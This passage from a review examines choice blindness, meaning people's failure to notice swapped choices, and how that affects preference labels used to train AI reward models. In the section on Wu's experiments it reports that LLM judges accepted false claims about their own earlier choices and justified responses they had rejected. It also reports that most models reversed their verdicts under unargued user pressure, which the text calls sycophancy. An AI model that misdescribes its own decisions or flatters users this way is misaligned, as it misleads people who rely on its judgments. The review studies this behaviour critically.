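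Distrust could make people look harder for a swap, or make them more willing to report one they would have noticed anyway. In the waiting-room and online experiments, people with a poor impression of the researchers also clicked "the other card" (or its online equivalent) slightly more often when there had been no swap. This suggests that they had become more willing to report a swap, whether or not they were also looking harder.

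### Noticing a swap and staying silent

Moore and Haggard also suggested in 2006 that participants might suspect a swap but not want to tell the experimenter. The Lund group replied that many of the nearly 500 people they had tested were astonished to learn of the trick. They argued that it would be odd for someone to notice a swap, hide it, and then insist that they would notice one. Hall and colleagues added that they had revealed the trick before asking shoppers one last time whether they had noticed it, so any social pressure should have led shoppers to claim falsely that they had. Shoppers who missed a swap were also just as confident in their choice as shoppers whose choice was not swapped.

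*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments, with 64 people in total, designed to look for covert detection, which means noticing a swap without saying so. In the first, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs on a screen and chose the more beautiful photograph in each pair. They explained 16 of their choices, 8 of which the computer had swapped. Before each explanation, they looked at their supposed choice for five seconds while an eye tracker measured one pupil, because pupils widen when people are surprised. At the end, the researchers told participants that some choices had been swapped and gave them an unannounced memory test, asking them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

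Participants reported 185 of the 328 swaps aloud (56%). They showed no sign of noticing 138 others, but later identified 115 of these (83%) and wrongly picked only about 3% of the unswapped pairs. Ten people never mentioned a swap while explaining their choices, yet later identified an average of 6.7 of the 8. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures. Most of the people who reported only some of the swaps had suspected that they had pressed the wrong key or that the experiment had gone wrong.

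The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, like the original study, and the results were less striking. The 23 participants reported 60% of swaps aloud but later identified only 20 (29%) of the 68 they had not reported. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, because participants also wrongly identified about 9% of the unswapped pairs. However, they failed to identify almost half of the swaps they had reported aloud, so the memory test probably also missed some swaps that they had noticed but not mentioned.

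Grassi and colleagues pool the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they did not report. The share differed greatly between photographs of varied scenes and photographs of strangers, whose faces people remember badly. The researchers expect memory to matter elsewhere too, for example in eyewitness studies where the false choice appears days after the real one.

Grassi and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the memory test. A participant might look at a pair on the sheet, remember explaining the picture on the left, realise that they prefer the one on the right, and only then work out that there must have been a swap. The pupil measurements help because they were taken when the picture appeared.

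The pupil measurements cover 35 people in the first experiment and 21 in the second. In both, pupils widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, even when people did not report the swap aloud. Pupil size predicted whether someone would report the swap with 51% and 46% accuracy, no better than chance.

There is much less evidence that pupils widened after swaps that people neither reported nor identified later. The first experiment had only 16 usable trials of this kind, from 11 people, and the widening was not statistically significant. It was significant in the second experiment. Those participants may have noticed the swaps and then forgotten which pairs were involved, or their pupils may have reacted to swaps they were never aware of.

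Members of the Lund group, Pärnamets and colleagues, had favoured the second explanation in 2023, when they also found wider pupils after unreported swaps. They attributed the effect to extra mental effort by people who did not know anything was wrong. Grassi and colleagues object that the 2023 study had no memory test, so its unreported swaps probably included many that people had noticed. In the experiment with colour photographs, people could later identify most of the swaps they had not reported, so the better explanation is that they noticed the swaps but did not say so. This explanation is less certain for the experiment with faces.

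### What remains of choice blindness

Grassi and colleagues call their evidence conclusive but accept that it may not fully apply to sleight-of-hand experiments. Someone using a computer can blame a wrong key press, whereas someone who has watched the experimenter hand them a card has little reason to doubt that it is the one they chose. Grassi and colleagues' participants also had plenty of time to look, and half of the choices they explained had been swapped.

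People's answers to open questions differed even more. When Grassi and colleagues asked whether anything about the first experiment had seemed special, 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the changed pictures before learning of the trick. In the 2005 study, Johansson and colleagues would have recorded only one later detection if they had stopped after asking whether anything seemed odd. Unless nearly all of their participants were hiding what they knew, the card trick fooled many of them.

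Some people also fail to report swaps when doing so is easy. The students in Marchant and colleagues' study could click "I chose the other card" as easily as "Eyes", and they should have been able to tell from the button that this answer was acceptable. The control group still reported only 18% of swaps. People filling in the moral survey could correct a reversed answer without accusing anyone, and those who did typically said they must have misread the question. Even so, about half of the reversals went uncorrected.

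The 87% of swaps that passed without comment in 2005 cannot be used to estimate how often people confabulate. Some participants were probably fooled and sincerely explained a choice they had not made, which is confabulation. Others may have known that they had picked the other face and played along, giving insincere reasons.

Others may have changed their minds. One of Grassi and colleagues' participants said that the two pictures looked similar but that the one in front of them was more vivid, and later correctly identified the swap. Someone like that may have come to prefer the new picture, as people sometimes do after a swap. Their reason may fairly explain why they like it now, but it doesn't explain why they made the original choice.

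In all of these cases, a person who cites a feature that only the rejected option had is giving a false explanation of their original choice. The wording doesn't show whether they believed the explanation. An experimenter can learn more by asking people directly whether they picked the option in front of them, though the question will make them suspicious.

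## Swapped choices in preference labelling for AI

People who compare AI responses might fail to notice a swapped choice, like the shoppers at the jam stall. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this by showing raters the response they had rejected and asking why they had picked it. Wu also told language models that they had made choices they had not made, and trained reward models on data in which some labels were reversed. Wu uses the three experiments together to argue that human preferences are too unstable for the way developers use them. The argument has a gap, because the swap in the first experiment did not change any labels.

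Wu recruited 50 fluent English speakers through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each of them read 20 short chatbot exchanges from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, and chose the better of two responses for each. After ten of the choices, raters saw a new page with a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked for a reason. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the response they had just rejected. It had no A or B label and did not show the other response, so raters had to rely on memory.

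Raters reported 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. The card trick with faces had produced a similar figure, 13%. Of the 50 raters, 39 reported none of their four swaps. Nine of these 39 described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so 20 raters in all showed some awareness of it. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for the share of swaps that raters did not report. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 200 swaps as independent even though each rater saw four of them.

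### What the raters' reasons described

Wu had four language models decide which of the two responses each reason described. Wu did not tell the models whether the rater had reported the swap. Wu checked their decisions by hand, and three more models then reviewed the reasons that seemed to describe the response on the page.

| What the reason described | Reasons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself ("This is not the answer I selected") | 18 | 9% |
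| The response on the page, which the rater had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| The response the rater had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Neither response in particular | 71 | 35.5% |

One exchange began with a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star. A rater chose a response explaining that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning and that people came to associate it with the Devil. The page then showed the other response, which calls Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The rater praised this second response as specific and accurate because it described Lucifer as "the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun". The chosen response made no such comparison, so this cannot be why the rater chose it. The reason is also a poor assessment of the second response, because the description fits Venus, but the response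 never mentions Venus or explains how Lucifer got the name.

The 42 reasons of this kind are the best evidence that raters can write false explanations of their own labels. Another 69 reasons described the response that the rater originally chose. For example, one rater praised the detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which appeared only in that response. This may well be the true reason for the choice. The rater either skimmed the page and wrote from memory, or noticed the swap and carried on. The other 71 reasons were vague, such as "Good response. I like it", and would fit any response, so the swap cannot test them. Raters therefore gave a demonstrably wrong reason in about a fifth of swaps, although they let nine-tenths pass.

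Even that fifth is uncertain. The second group of models changed the category of 13 reasons, which is a lot compared with the 42 that ended up in the category under review. Two responses to the same question also tend to overlap, so some reasons might seem to describe the rejected response even without a swap. Wu could have used 300 reasons from ordinary trials to measure how often this happens, but reports the sorting only for reasons from swapped trials.

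### Why the labels stayed correct

Some of the raters who said nothing may have noticed the swap, as many of Grassi and colleagues' participants did. They had a motive to keep quiet, because Wu admitted only people with an approval rate of at least 95% on the site. Wu argues that whether they noticed makes no difference to AI training, because annotation platforms do not measure raters' pupils, and a rater who notices and says nothing corrupts the data as much as one who is fooled.

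But the raters had already clicked on their preferred response when the swapped page appeared. A platform would have recorded that click as the preference label, and nothing they wrote or left out on the next page would have changed it. A rater could have a good reason for preferring one response, then lose track of which was which and praise the wrong one. The experiment shows that written reasons can be wrong, but it doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong.

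If the platform itself had recorded the wrong choice, a rater's failure to report it would do harm. Wu mentions a real case, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and people found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release. Judging by Wu's 9%, raters would rarely report such a bug while explaining their choices. Reading their reasons would reveal more, since in 87 of the 200 swaps (43.5%) the rater either reported the problem or described the response that was not on the page.

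Raters on professional platforms might also catch more swaps, since their screens often show both responses throughout. Wu acknowledges this, and notes that requiring written reasons could make people either more or less likely to report a swap.

### Telling a model that it chose the other response

Developers sometimes use LLM judges in place of people, so Wu also tested 15 models from eight companies. Each model read 200 pairs of responses from the same dataset, picked one response from each pair and explained its choice. Wu's next message congratulated the model on preferring the response it had rejected and asked what made that one stronger. In a control condition, the message named the response the model had picked.

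Nine of the 15 models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false claims. In one example, it called Response A unhelpful, repetitive and vague, but after Wu falsely told it that it had preferred A, it praised A as focused, clear and relevant.

A model can pass this test without knowing anything about itself because it can look up its earlier answer in the conversation, which the human raters could not do. Wu repeated the test with models that had given only a letter and no explanation. Four of the 15 then accepted significantly more false claims, and the rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model changed in the opposite direction, and six still caught nearly all of the false claims. Wu's abstract says that removing the earlier reasoning makes blindness surge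 to over 50%, which describes DeepSeek-R1 but not most of the models.

The letter was still in the conversation, so even DeepSeek-R1 had the information to correct the claim. It may have relied on its earlier explanation, as Wu suggests. It may also have treated the message as a request to make the best case for the other response. Like Bortolotti's shopper Swati, a model that answers such a request is giving a justification, not necessarily a report of what it did before.

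Other work also suggests that models treat a choice as theirs because the conversation presents it that way. Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found that a model tends to stick to its earlier answer when it can see that answer. This bias almost vanished when they told the model that the answer came from a different model of similar size.

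In a third condition, Wu named the model's choice correctly but said, without giving an argument, that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the 13 models with usable data (a coding error spoiled this condition for the other two), the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. Many of these models had just shown that they could keep track of their choice, so they were changing it to suit the user, which researchers call sycophancy. This is not confabulation, because the model need not misdescribe its first choice. It can still mislead anyone who reads only the final verdict and its reasons, which may not mention the user's remark.

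Wu also found that models accepted more false claims when their first preference was weak, and connects this to human uncertainty about close calls. However, Wu counted a preference as strong if it matched the dataset's human label and weak if it did not. A model with a "weak" preference had therefore picked the response that people rejected, and was then falsely told it had picked the one they preferred. The models may have been more likely to defend the better response, whichever one they had picked. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may behave differently.

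### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Wu's last experiment starts from the assumption that some labels are wrong, whatever the cause. A short calculation shows what to expect. Suppose raters prefer response A to response B with probability p, and something then reverses each label with probability e. A label can favour A because the rater preferred A and the label survived, or because the rater preferred B and the label flipped:

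P(label favours A) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If raters prefer A to B 80% of the time and a fifth of the labels are flipped, the labels show A as preferred with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits these labels gives A and B scores that differ by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that A is labelled as preferred. The flipped labels therefore reduce the score gap from ln(0.80 / 0.20), or 1.39, to ln(0.68 / 0.32), or 0.75.

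| True chance of preferring A | Chance that the label favours A, with 20% flips | Score gap without flips | Score gap with flips | Share of the gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 60% |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 54% |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 2.94 | 1.21 | 41% |

Response A stays ahead in every row because random flips pull each probability towards 0.5 but cannot push it past 0.5 unless more than half of the labels flip. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so a reward model trained on enough flipped labels could lose almost half of its score gap in the middle row with no change in accuracy.

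When the number of labels is limited, flipped labels make the reward model slightly less accurate. If a fifth of the labels flip, a 55% preference appears as 53%, which is harder to distinguish from a coin toss, so the reward model gets more of the close pairs wrong. The lead over 50% shrinks to 0.6 of its size, so a developer needs nearly three times as many labels (1 / 0.6² ≈ 2.8) to establish the order of a close pair with the same confidence.

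Wu reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels on the 160,800 training pairs in the HH-RLHF dataset. Wu then trained two kinds of model on each version, a small one based on DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and a larger one based on Gemma 2, with 2 billion. The test measured the average gap between the models' scores for preferred and rejected responses on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. Wu estimates that reversing 16.3% of the training labels halves the gap for the small model, and that reversing 32.6% halves it for the larger one.

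The figure for the small model is about what the calculation predicts. The figure for the larger model is higher than predicted, because 25% flips would cut every gap at least in half in a reward model that fitted the label probabilities exactly. Real reward models see each pair once and generalise from other pairs, so the formula describes them only roughly. HH-RLHF also contained errors before Wu added any. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original labels were wrong, because Anthropic's researchers and its raters agreed only about 63% of the time.

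Wu says that accuracy stays virtually unchanged while all this happens, but it does reflect some of the damage, though only part of it. Accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips, which a developer could easily overlook, by 2.5 points at 20% and by 4.5 points at 30%. The model's accuracy was never close to 100%, so these drops are better compared with the 17.4-point drop at 50% flips, where the labels are pure noise and accuracy is no better than chance. By the time 30% of the labels had flipped, the model had lost about a quarter of the accuracy it could lose.

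Earlier work that Wu cites also found reward models fairly robust when fewer than 30–40% of the labels were flipped at random. The effect on the finished language model may be larger. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that 10% more flipped labels can lower a model's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, by 30%. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) found that quality fell steadily as more labels were flipped in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model.

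### When a smaller gap matters

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why the size of the gaps between scores matters. During reinforcement learning, the language model produces several responses and shifts towards those with higher scores. If the scores are nearly equal, it shifts only slightly. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when the variance of the scores is low, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Halving all the gaps cuts the variance to a quarter, which raises their lower bound on training time by about 60%.

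Flipped labels shrink the gaps between scores unevenly. In the calculation above, a 95% preference kept 41% of its gap and a 55% preference kept 60%. Developers can undo a uniform loss by multiplying all the scores by a constant, which Razin and colleagues note is common. With an uneven loss, the rescaled reward model would give too little weight to clear differences and too much to slight ones.

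Wu looked for practical harm from flipped labels using best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. For each of 200 prompts, a model wrote 64 responses. Reward models trained on flipped labels picked responses, and the reward model trained on the original labels graded the picks. When the original-label model also did the picking, selection raised the average grade by 0.335. When 50% of the labels were flipped, selection did not raise the average grade, although the scores from the reward model trained on those labels kept rising as N grew.

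The best-of-N experiment adds less than it seems to. Labels that are pure noise could not have produced a useful reward model. The highest of 64 scores is never lower than the highest of the first 32, so the scores of the chosen responses would rise with N under any reward model. The original reward model graded the responses, so the experiment measures agreement with that model and does not establish that people would like the responses less. Best-of-N selection, like accuracy, depends only on the order of the scores, so smaller gaps between scores alone would not have changed which responses were chosen. Where flawed models picked worse responses, they had ranked some of them wrongly.

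Wu found that reversing labels damaged reward models much more when the pairs had close scores. Wu reversed the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, and in a separate run the 30% with the largest. Reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed what the reward models learned, and the small model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Reversing the clearest pairs changed 23% of its rankings. Wu says that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns, and takes the result as a warning about choice blindness, which is likely to be most common where the options are close.

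The formula suggests the opposite. Reversing every label on a pair where 55% of raters prefer A changes the ideal gap from 0.20 to −0.20. On a pair where 90% prefer A, it changes the gap from 2.20 to −2.20, a far bigger error. The discrepancy might arise because the score gap measures a reward model's confidence, which may differ from how divided the raters were. Developers should see the result repeated before they rely on it.

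### Errors that lean one way

All of these calculations assume that flips are equally likely in both directions. Xu and colleagues argue that the flip rate depends on the pair, for example because long responses tire raters out. That alone would shrink some gaps more than others, but the order can reverse if errors favour one kind of response. Suppose 40% of careful raters prefer the longer of two responses, but a fifth of all raters are distracted and pick the longer one automatically. Raters then choose the longer response with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. A reward model would learn to prefer the response that most careful raters rejected, and its measured accuracy would not reveal the problem if the test labels came from the same raters.

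When each pair has only one label, nobody can reliably identify the reversed labels afterwards. Luo and colleagues prove this for the simple case where a label is equally likely to be intact or reversed. Even an analyst who knew the true score gap d for a pair would have at least a 1 / (1 + e^|d|) chance of misjudging whether its label was reversed. The minimum error rate is 20% for an 80% preference and 45% for a 55% preference, compared with 50% for guessing.

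Developers can still limit the damage from swapped labels. Luo and colleagues give each label a weight, lower it when the label strongly conflicts with the predictions of the model being trained, and reverse the label in extreme cases. With 10–30% of labels flipped at random, their method's win rate did not fall as the number of flips grew, and it beat ordinary DPO on clean labels. The method depends on most labels being correct, so it protects less against a bias that many raters share.

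### Asking the same person twice

Researchers can test the stability of labels directly by asking people to judge the same pairs again, without swapping their choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten people who had compared chatbot responses to their own questions. Some of the responses drew on personal information about the person asking. Three days later, the participants judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

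If each choice had an independent 20% chance of departing from the rater's usual preference, two choices would agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is also 68%. So these data are consistent with about one label in five going against the rater's usual preference. The estimate is rough because it comes from ten people. It may also be too high, because some participants who did not pick the same response again may have answered "about the same" instead of reversing their choice. But participants were judging answers to their own questions, where one might expect firm preferences.

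Some judgments are more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then re-rated some pairs after a long delay with the order reversed. No rating changed by more than one point. But similarity is a narrower question than which response is better, and a one-point change on a preference scale could turn "slightly better" into a tie.

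Wu's raters agreed with the original labels in HH-RLHF only 56.1% of the time, which Wu takes as a sign that many labels are unstable. But the raters and the original labellers were different people, and each may have had a settled preference for a different response. Distinguishing unstable preferences from differences in taste requires asking the same person more than once.

### Answers without a preference behind them

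A rater may sometimes have no usual preference to depart from. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same survey question months apart often gave answers close to random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the data used to train AI contain many non-attitudes, and that developers should check for them before deciding how to combine raters' answers.

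In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses, someone wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered its help. The same person scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another person gave 89 and then 15 to a correct explanation of the rules of geocaching, a treasure-hunting game.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a rater scored identical responses from the same model at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The rater may have seen the answer as balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases looked like carelessness, such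 as a score of 47 for a chatbot that had merely repeated the question. In the last case, the rater seemed to have a real opinion that was not yet settled.

The difference between a non-attitude and a constructed preference matters for training. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a reward model can reasonably learn. If someone has no preference, there is nothing to learn, and any reason they give for a score would be invented. The researchers inferred the type of each case largely from its content, and they concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce identical scores. They also selected only inconsistent cases and give conflicting estimates of how common these are in PRISM (20% of similar pairs in one place and 55% in another), so the examples are better evidence that the problem exists than of its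 size.

They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100 (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs that asked for the same thing in different words. Across three such pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to another version of it. But only one researcher decided which requests were equivalent. Raters on average scored the first reactor request, which mentions ignoring alarms, 15 points higher than the second, so some may have seen a real difference.

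For 18.6% of the requests, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful. To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect in a random set of that person's ratings, and counted a higher ratio as more inconsistent. This measure did not involve asking anyone the same question again.

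This penalises careful raters. Li and colleagues wrote requests to range from harmless to clearly harmful. Someone who gives 10 to a question about avoiding self-injury and 90 to a request for methods has read both closely, but gets a worse ratio than someone who gives 90 to anything on the subject. This may also explain why the "consistent" half of the raters scored requests 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are biased towards leniency, but the measure could just as well have selected people who react to the topic as "consistent".

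The 18.6% is hard to reconstruct. In the detailed analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters at a time and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11 requests. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% may combine two separate comparisons. Li and colleagues chose the requests to provoke disagreement and placed 64% of them near the middle of their scale of harm, where a small change in who votes can alter the result. The share of reversed verdicts would probably be lower for ordinary requests. Ghafouri and colleagues say they do not know whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

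Repeating a few pairs for each rater is a cheaper and clearer check, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend it too. It can reveal labels that change from one day to the next, but it can't detect a rater who is consistent for the wrong reason. In their example, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass every repeat test, even though the developer meant something else.

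## Comparing the weights people report with the weights their choices show

A rater can choose consistently and still be wrong about what drives the choices. Researchers can check for this by having people choose repeatedly between options with the same few attributes, such as homes that differ in size, commute and kitchen. With enough choices, they can use a statistical model to estimate how much weight each attribute carried, then compare those weights with the ones people say they used.

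Suppose a home's value to someone is the sum of its scores on three attributes, each multiplied by a weight.

| Attribute | Home A's score | Home B's score | Weight shown by choices | Weight reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Short commute | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Kitchen | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the weights that the choices show, home A is worth (0.8 × 0.75) + (0.4 × 0.25) + (0.1 × 0.50) = 0.75 and home B is worth 0.65, so this person should usually pick A. With the reported weights, A is worth about 0.68 and B is worth 0.90, so someone who chose the way this person describes would pick B.

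Researchers see only the choices, so they have to work backwards to the weights. They can use the same function that connects a reward model's scores to preference labels:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(β × (value of A − value of B))

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the more valuable option. If β is 10, the person picks home A about 73% of the time. Software searches for the weights and the β that best explain all the person's choices. One choice reveals little, because many sets of weights would favour A, but a hundred choices can narrow them down.

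Researchers often measure accuracy by the correlation between the two sets of weights, which is 1 when they rise and fall exactly in step. In the example it is 0.72, so the two sets can be fairly highly correlated even when the reported weights predict some choices wrongly.

### What choosers could report

Morris and colleagues used this method in five studies with 723 choosers and 421 observers. Each chooser made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two real films, with nine attributes shown in a table. The homes were hypothetical, but people who chose films later had to watch the trailer for one of their picks. Choosers had to wait seven seconds before each choice, to discourage them from clicking through. After making their choices, they reported how much they had cared about each attribute.

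The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights their choices showed was 0.80 in the first study of homes. It was 0.86 in a second study of homes, which gave each person a different set of choices, and 0.57 for films.

About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. These people could get a perfect correlation just by naming that attribute. Excluding them lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. When only the three attributes with the most weight for each person were counted, the correlations for homes also stayed high (0.71 and 0.80), though the one for films fell to 0.42. People therefore knew more than just which attributes they had ignored.

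Morris and colleagues also asked how people had combined the attributes. Someone might add up weighted scores, as in the example, or take a shortcut by using one attribute alone, giving equal weight to every attribute they care about, or noting which home is better on each attribute but ignoring by how much. Some of these shortcuts can be combined, which makes six possible methods. In the two studies of homes, 35% and 36% of people correctly identified their whole method, as did 47% in the study of films. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

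One in six is a weak benchmark, because 40% of people across the studies used the full weighted sum. An outsider who gave that answer for everyone would have been right about as often as the choosers were. People who used a particular shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as people who did not. This is better evidence that people knew something about their own methods, because giving the same answer for everyone could not produce that difference.

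The paid observers, who saw the same choices, had average correlations of roughly 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the choosers'. An attentive outsider could infer much of what people knew about their choices of homes, but far less of what they knew about their choices of films. Choosers with more experience of renting homes or picking films were no more accurate, which counts against the idea that choosers did better than observers only because they remembered their past decisions.

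Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues tested whether reasoning ability, attention, self-insight questionnaires and other measures predicted it, and none did. If the same is true of raters, a developer cannot find the reliable ones by asking them how well they know themselves.

The results for weights would have surprised most experts. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted a correlation of 0.80, and none predicted a higher one. Senior faculty gave the lowest predictions, averaging 0.32. The experts were much better at predicting how many people would identify their whole method, with an average guess of 36%.

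### Motives that people may not want to admit

Selfishness is more awkward to report than a liking for large kitchens, but choices about money can reveal it. In *Self-inferred desires to benefit self and other*, Carlson, Yu and Crockett had 71 people make choices that benefited either themselves or a charity, and asked how strongly they wanted each outcome. Such choices imply how much people value the charity's money relative to their own. For example, someone who gives up $2 so that a charity gets $3, but won't give up $3 so that it gets $2, values a dollar for the charity at between $0.67 and $1.50 of their own money.

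*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* extended this approach to five experiments with 2,191 people. Participants' reports of what they wanted correlated strongly with the preferences their choices showed, and were more accurate than observers' inferences. The researchers also shifted people's social preferences experimentally, and the reports changed to match. Someone repeating a fixed belief, such as "I'm a generous person", would not have reported the change. This is some evidence that the reports were grounded in people's actual preferences, although people might have noticed that they were choosing differently and inferred that their preferences had changed.

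The reports were also biased, because people whose motives departed from their own standards tended to distort how much they had wanted to help others. In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues found a similar problem in people's memory of their choices. Across five experiments with 3,190 people, participants tended to recall being more generous than they had been, even when they were paid to be accurate. This happened mainly among people whose choices had violated their own idea of fairness. People who infer their motive from a flattering memory of their choice will probably get the motive wrong too.

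Raters may face a milder version of this. A rater who believes that good raters check the facts may be uncomfortable admitting, even to themselves, that they chose an answer because it was longer.

### Less accurate reports about schools, jobs and songs

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, reached a gloomier conclusion. In four studies, people made 14 choices, each between three hypothetical schools that differed on seven or eight attributes, such as graduation rate. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The researchers calculated the corresponding percentage from the choices:

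weight of an attribute = 100 × (its spread) / (sum of all the spreads)

An attribute's spread is how much more the person values its best level than its worst. The average correlation between the stated and calculated weights was between 0.45 and 0.54. It was as low as 0.34 when people rated each attribute's importance from 1 to 9 instead. Parents of teenagers did no better than a general online sample. In 16–21% of choices, a person's stated and calculated weights pointed to different schools.

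Fourteen choices are too few to estimate a person's weights precisely, so even people who followed their stated weights exactly would not show a perfect correlation. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated such people and found average correlations of 0.69–0.79. Real people's correlations were clearly lower.

Some people also saw an overall grade for each school from an invented ratings website, and they seemed to underestimate the influence of this grade in particular. It carried 12–17% of the weight in their choices, but they reported giving it only 6–12%. The formula may exaggerate the gap because a spread can't be negative, so random error in the estimates gives some weight even to an attribute that a person ignored.

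The researchers found similar correlations in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), averaging 0.48–0.51 for choices of homes, jobs, romantic partners and colleges, and 0.39 for songs. People were confident in their reports, rating their accuracy at around 80 out of 100. But the analysis differed slightly, and simulated people with perfect self-knowledge now reached only 0.59–0.65. Real people did significantly worse than the simulated ones for homes, but not for the other three kinds of choice that were simulated.

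Another measure shows the remaining error more clearly, but it still puts people much closer to perfect self-knowledge than to ignorance. Real people's stated and calculated weights predicted different choices 14–17% of the time, compared with 6–7% for the simulated people who knew their weights perfectly and about 67% for simulated people who chose at random.

Some of the apparent error in people's stated weights may come from the statistical model. In a study of choices about homes, participants made a second set of choices one or two days after the first. Weights calculated from the first set predicted 93% of those choices but only 84% of the new ones. The weights participants had stated in the first session predicted 82% of the new choices, almost as many as the calculated weights did, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they barely knew what they valued.

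The correlations of about 0.5 and 0.8 also conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers calculated them differently. Morris and colleagues compared the nine weights within each person. If everyone cares a lot about size and little about the kitchen, and says so, everyone gets a high score. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and checked whether the people who gave it more weight than others did also reported giving it more. This test is harder, because knowing what people generally value doesn't raise the score.

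The tasks differed too. Cash and Oppenheimer argue that making people choose 100 times tires them and pushes them towards relying on one attribute. Morris and colleagues accept that repeated, low-stakes choices may encourage simple strategies that are easier to report. But Cash and Oppenheimer's model pulls each person's weights towards the group average, so it misrepresents anyone who did use only one attribute. *Worth the Weight* has since applied their method to language models.

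### Why the older experiments found so much less

The shoppers in the stocking study denied the influence of position even when an interviewer named it, so naming a cause afterwards is not enough to make people recognise it. Morris and colleagues' participants saw every attribute in a table throughout the task, and knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, though not that they would have to describe it later. The shoppers, by contrast, had no reason to think of position as a factor in their choice. Nisbett and Wilson always accepted that people know what they are attending to, though *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that many sceptics forget this.

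Morris and colleagues' studies also could not have found a position effect like the one in the stocking study. The researchers shuffled which home appeared on which side, and their model had no weight for position. They excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. Such a person may not be reading the table, so the exclusion makes sense in a study of how people weigh attributes, but it removes the people whose choices depended most on position.

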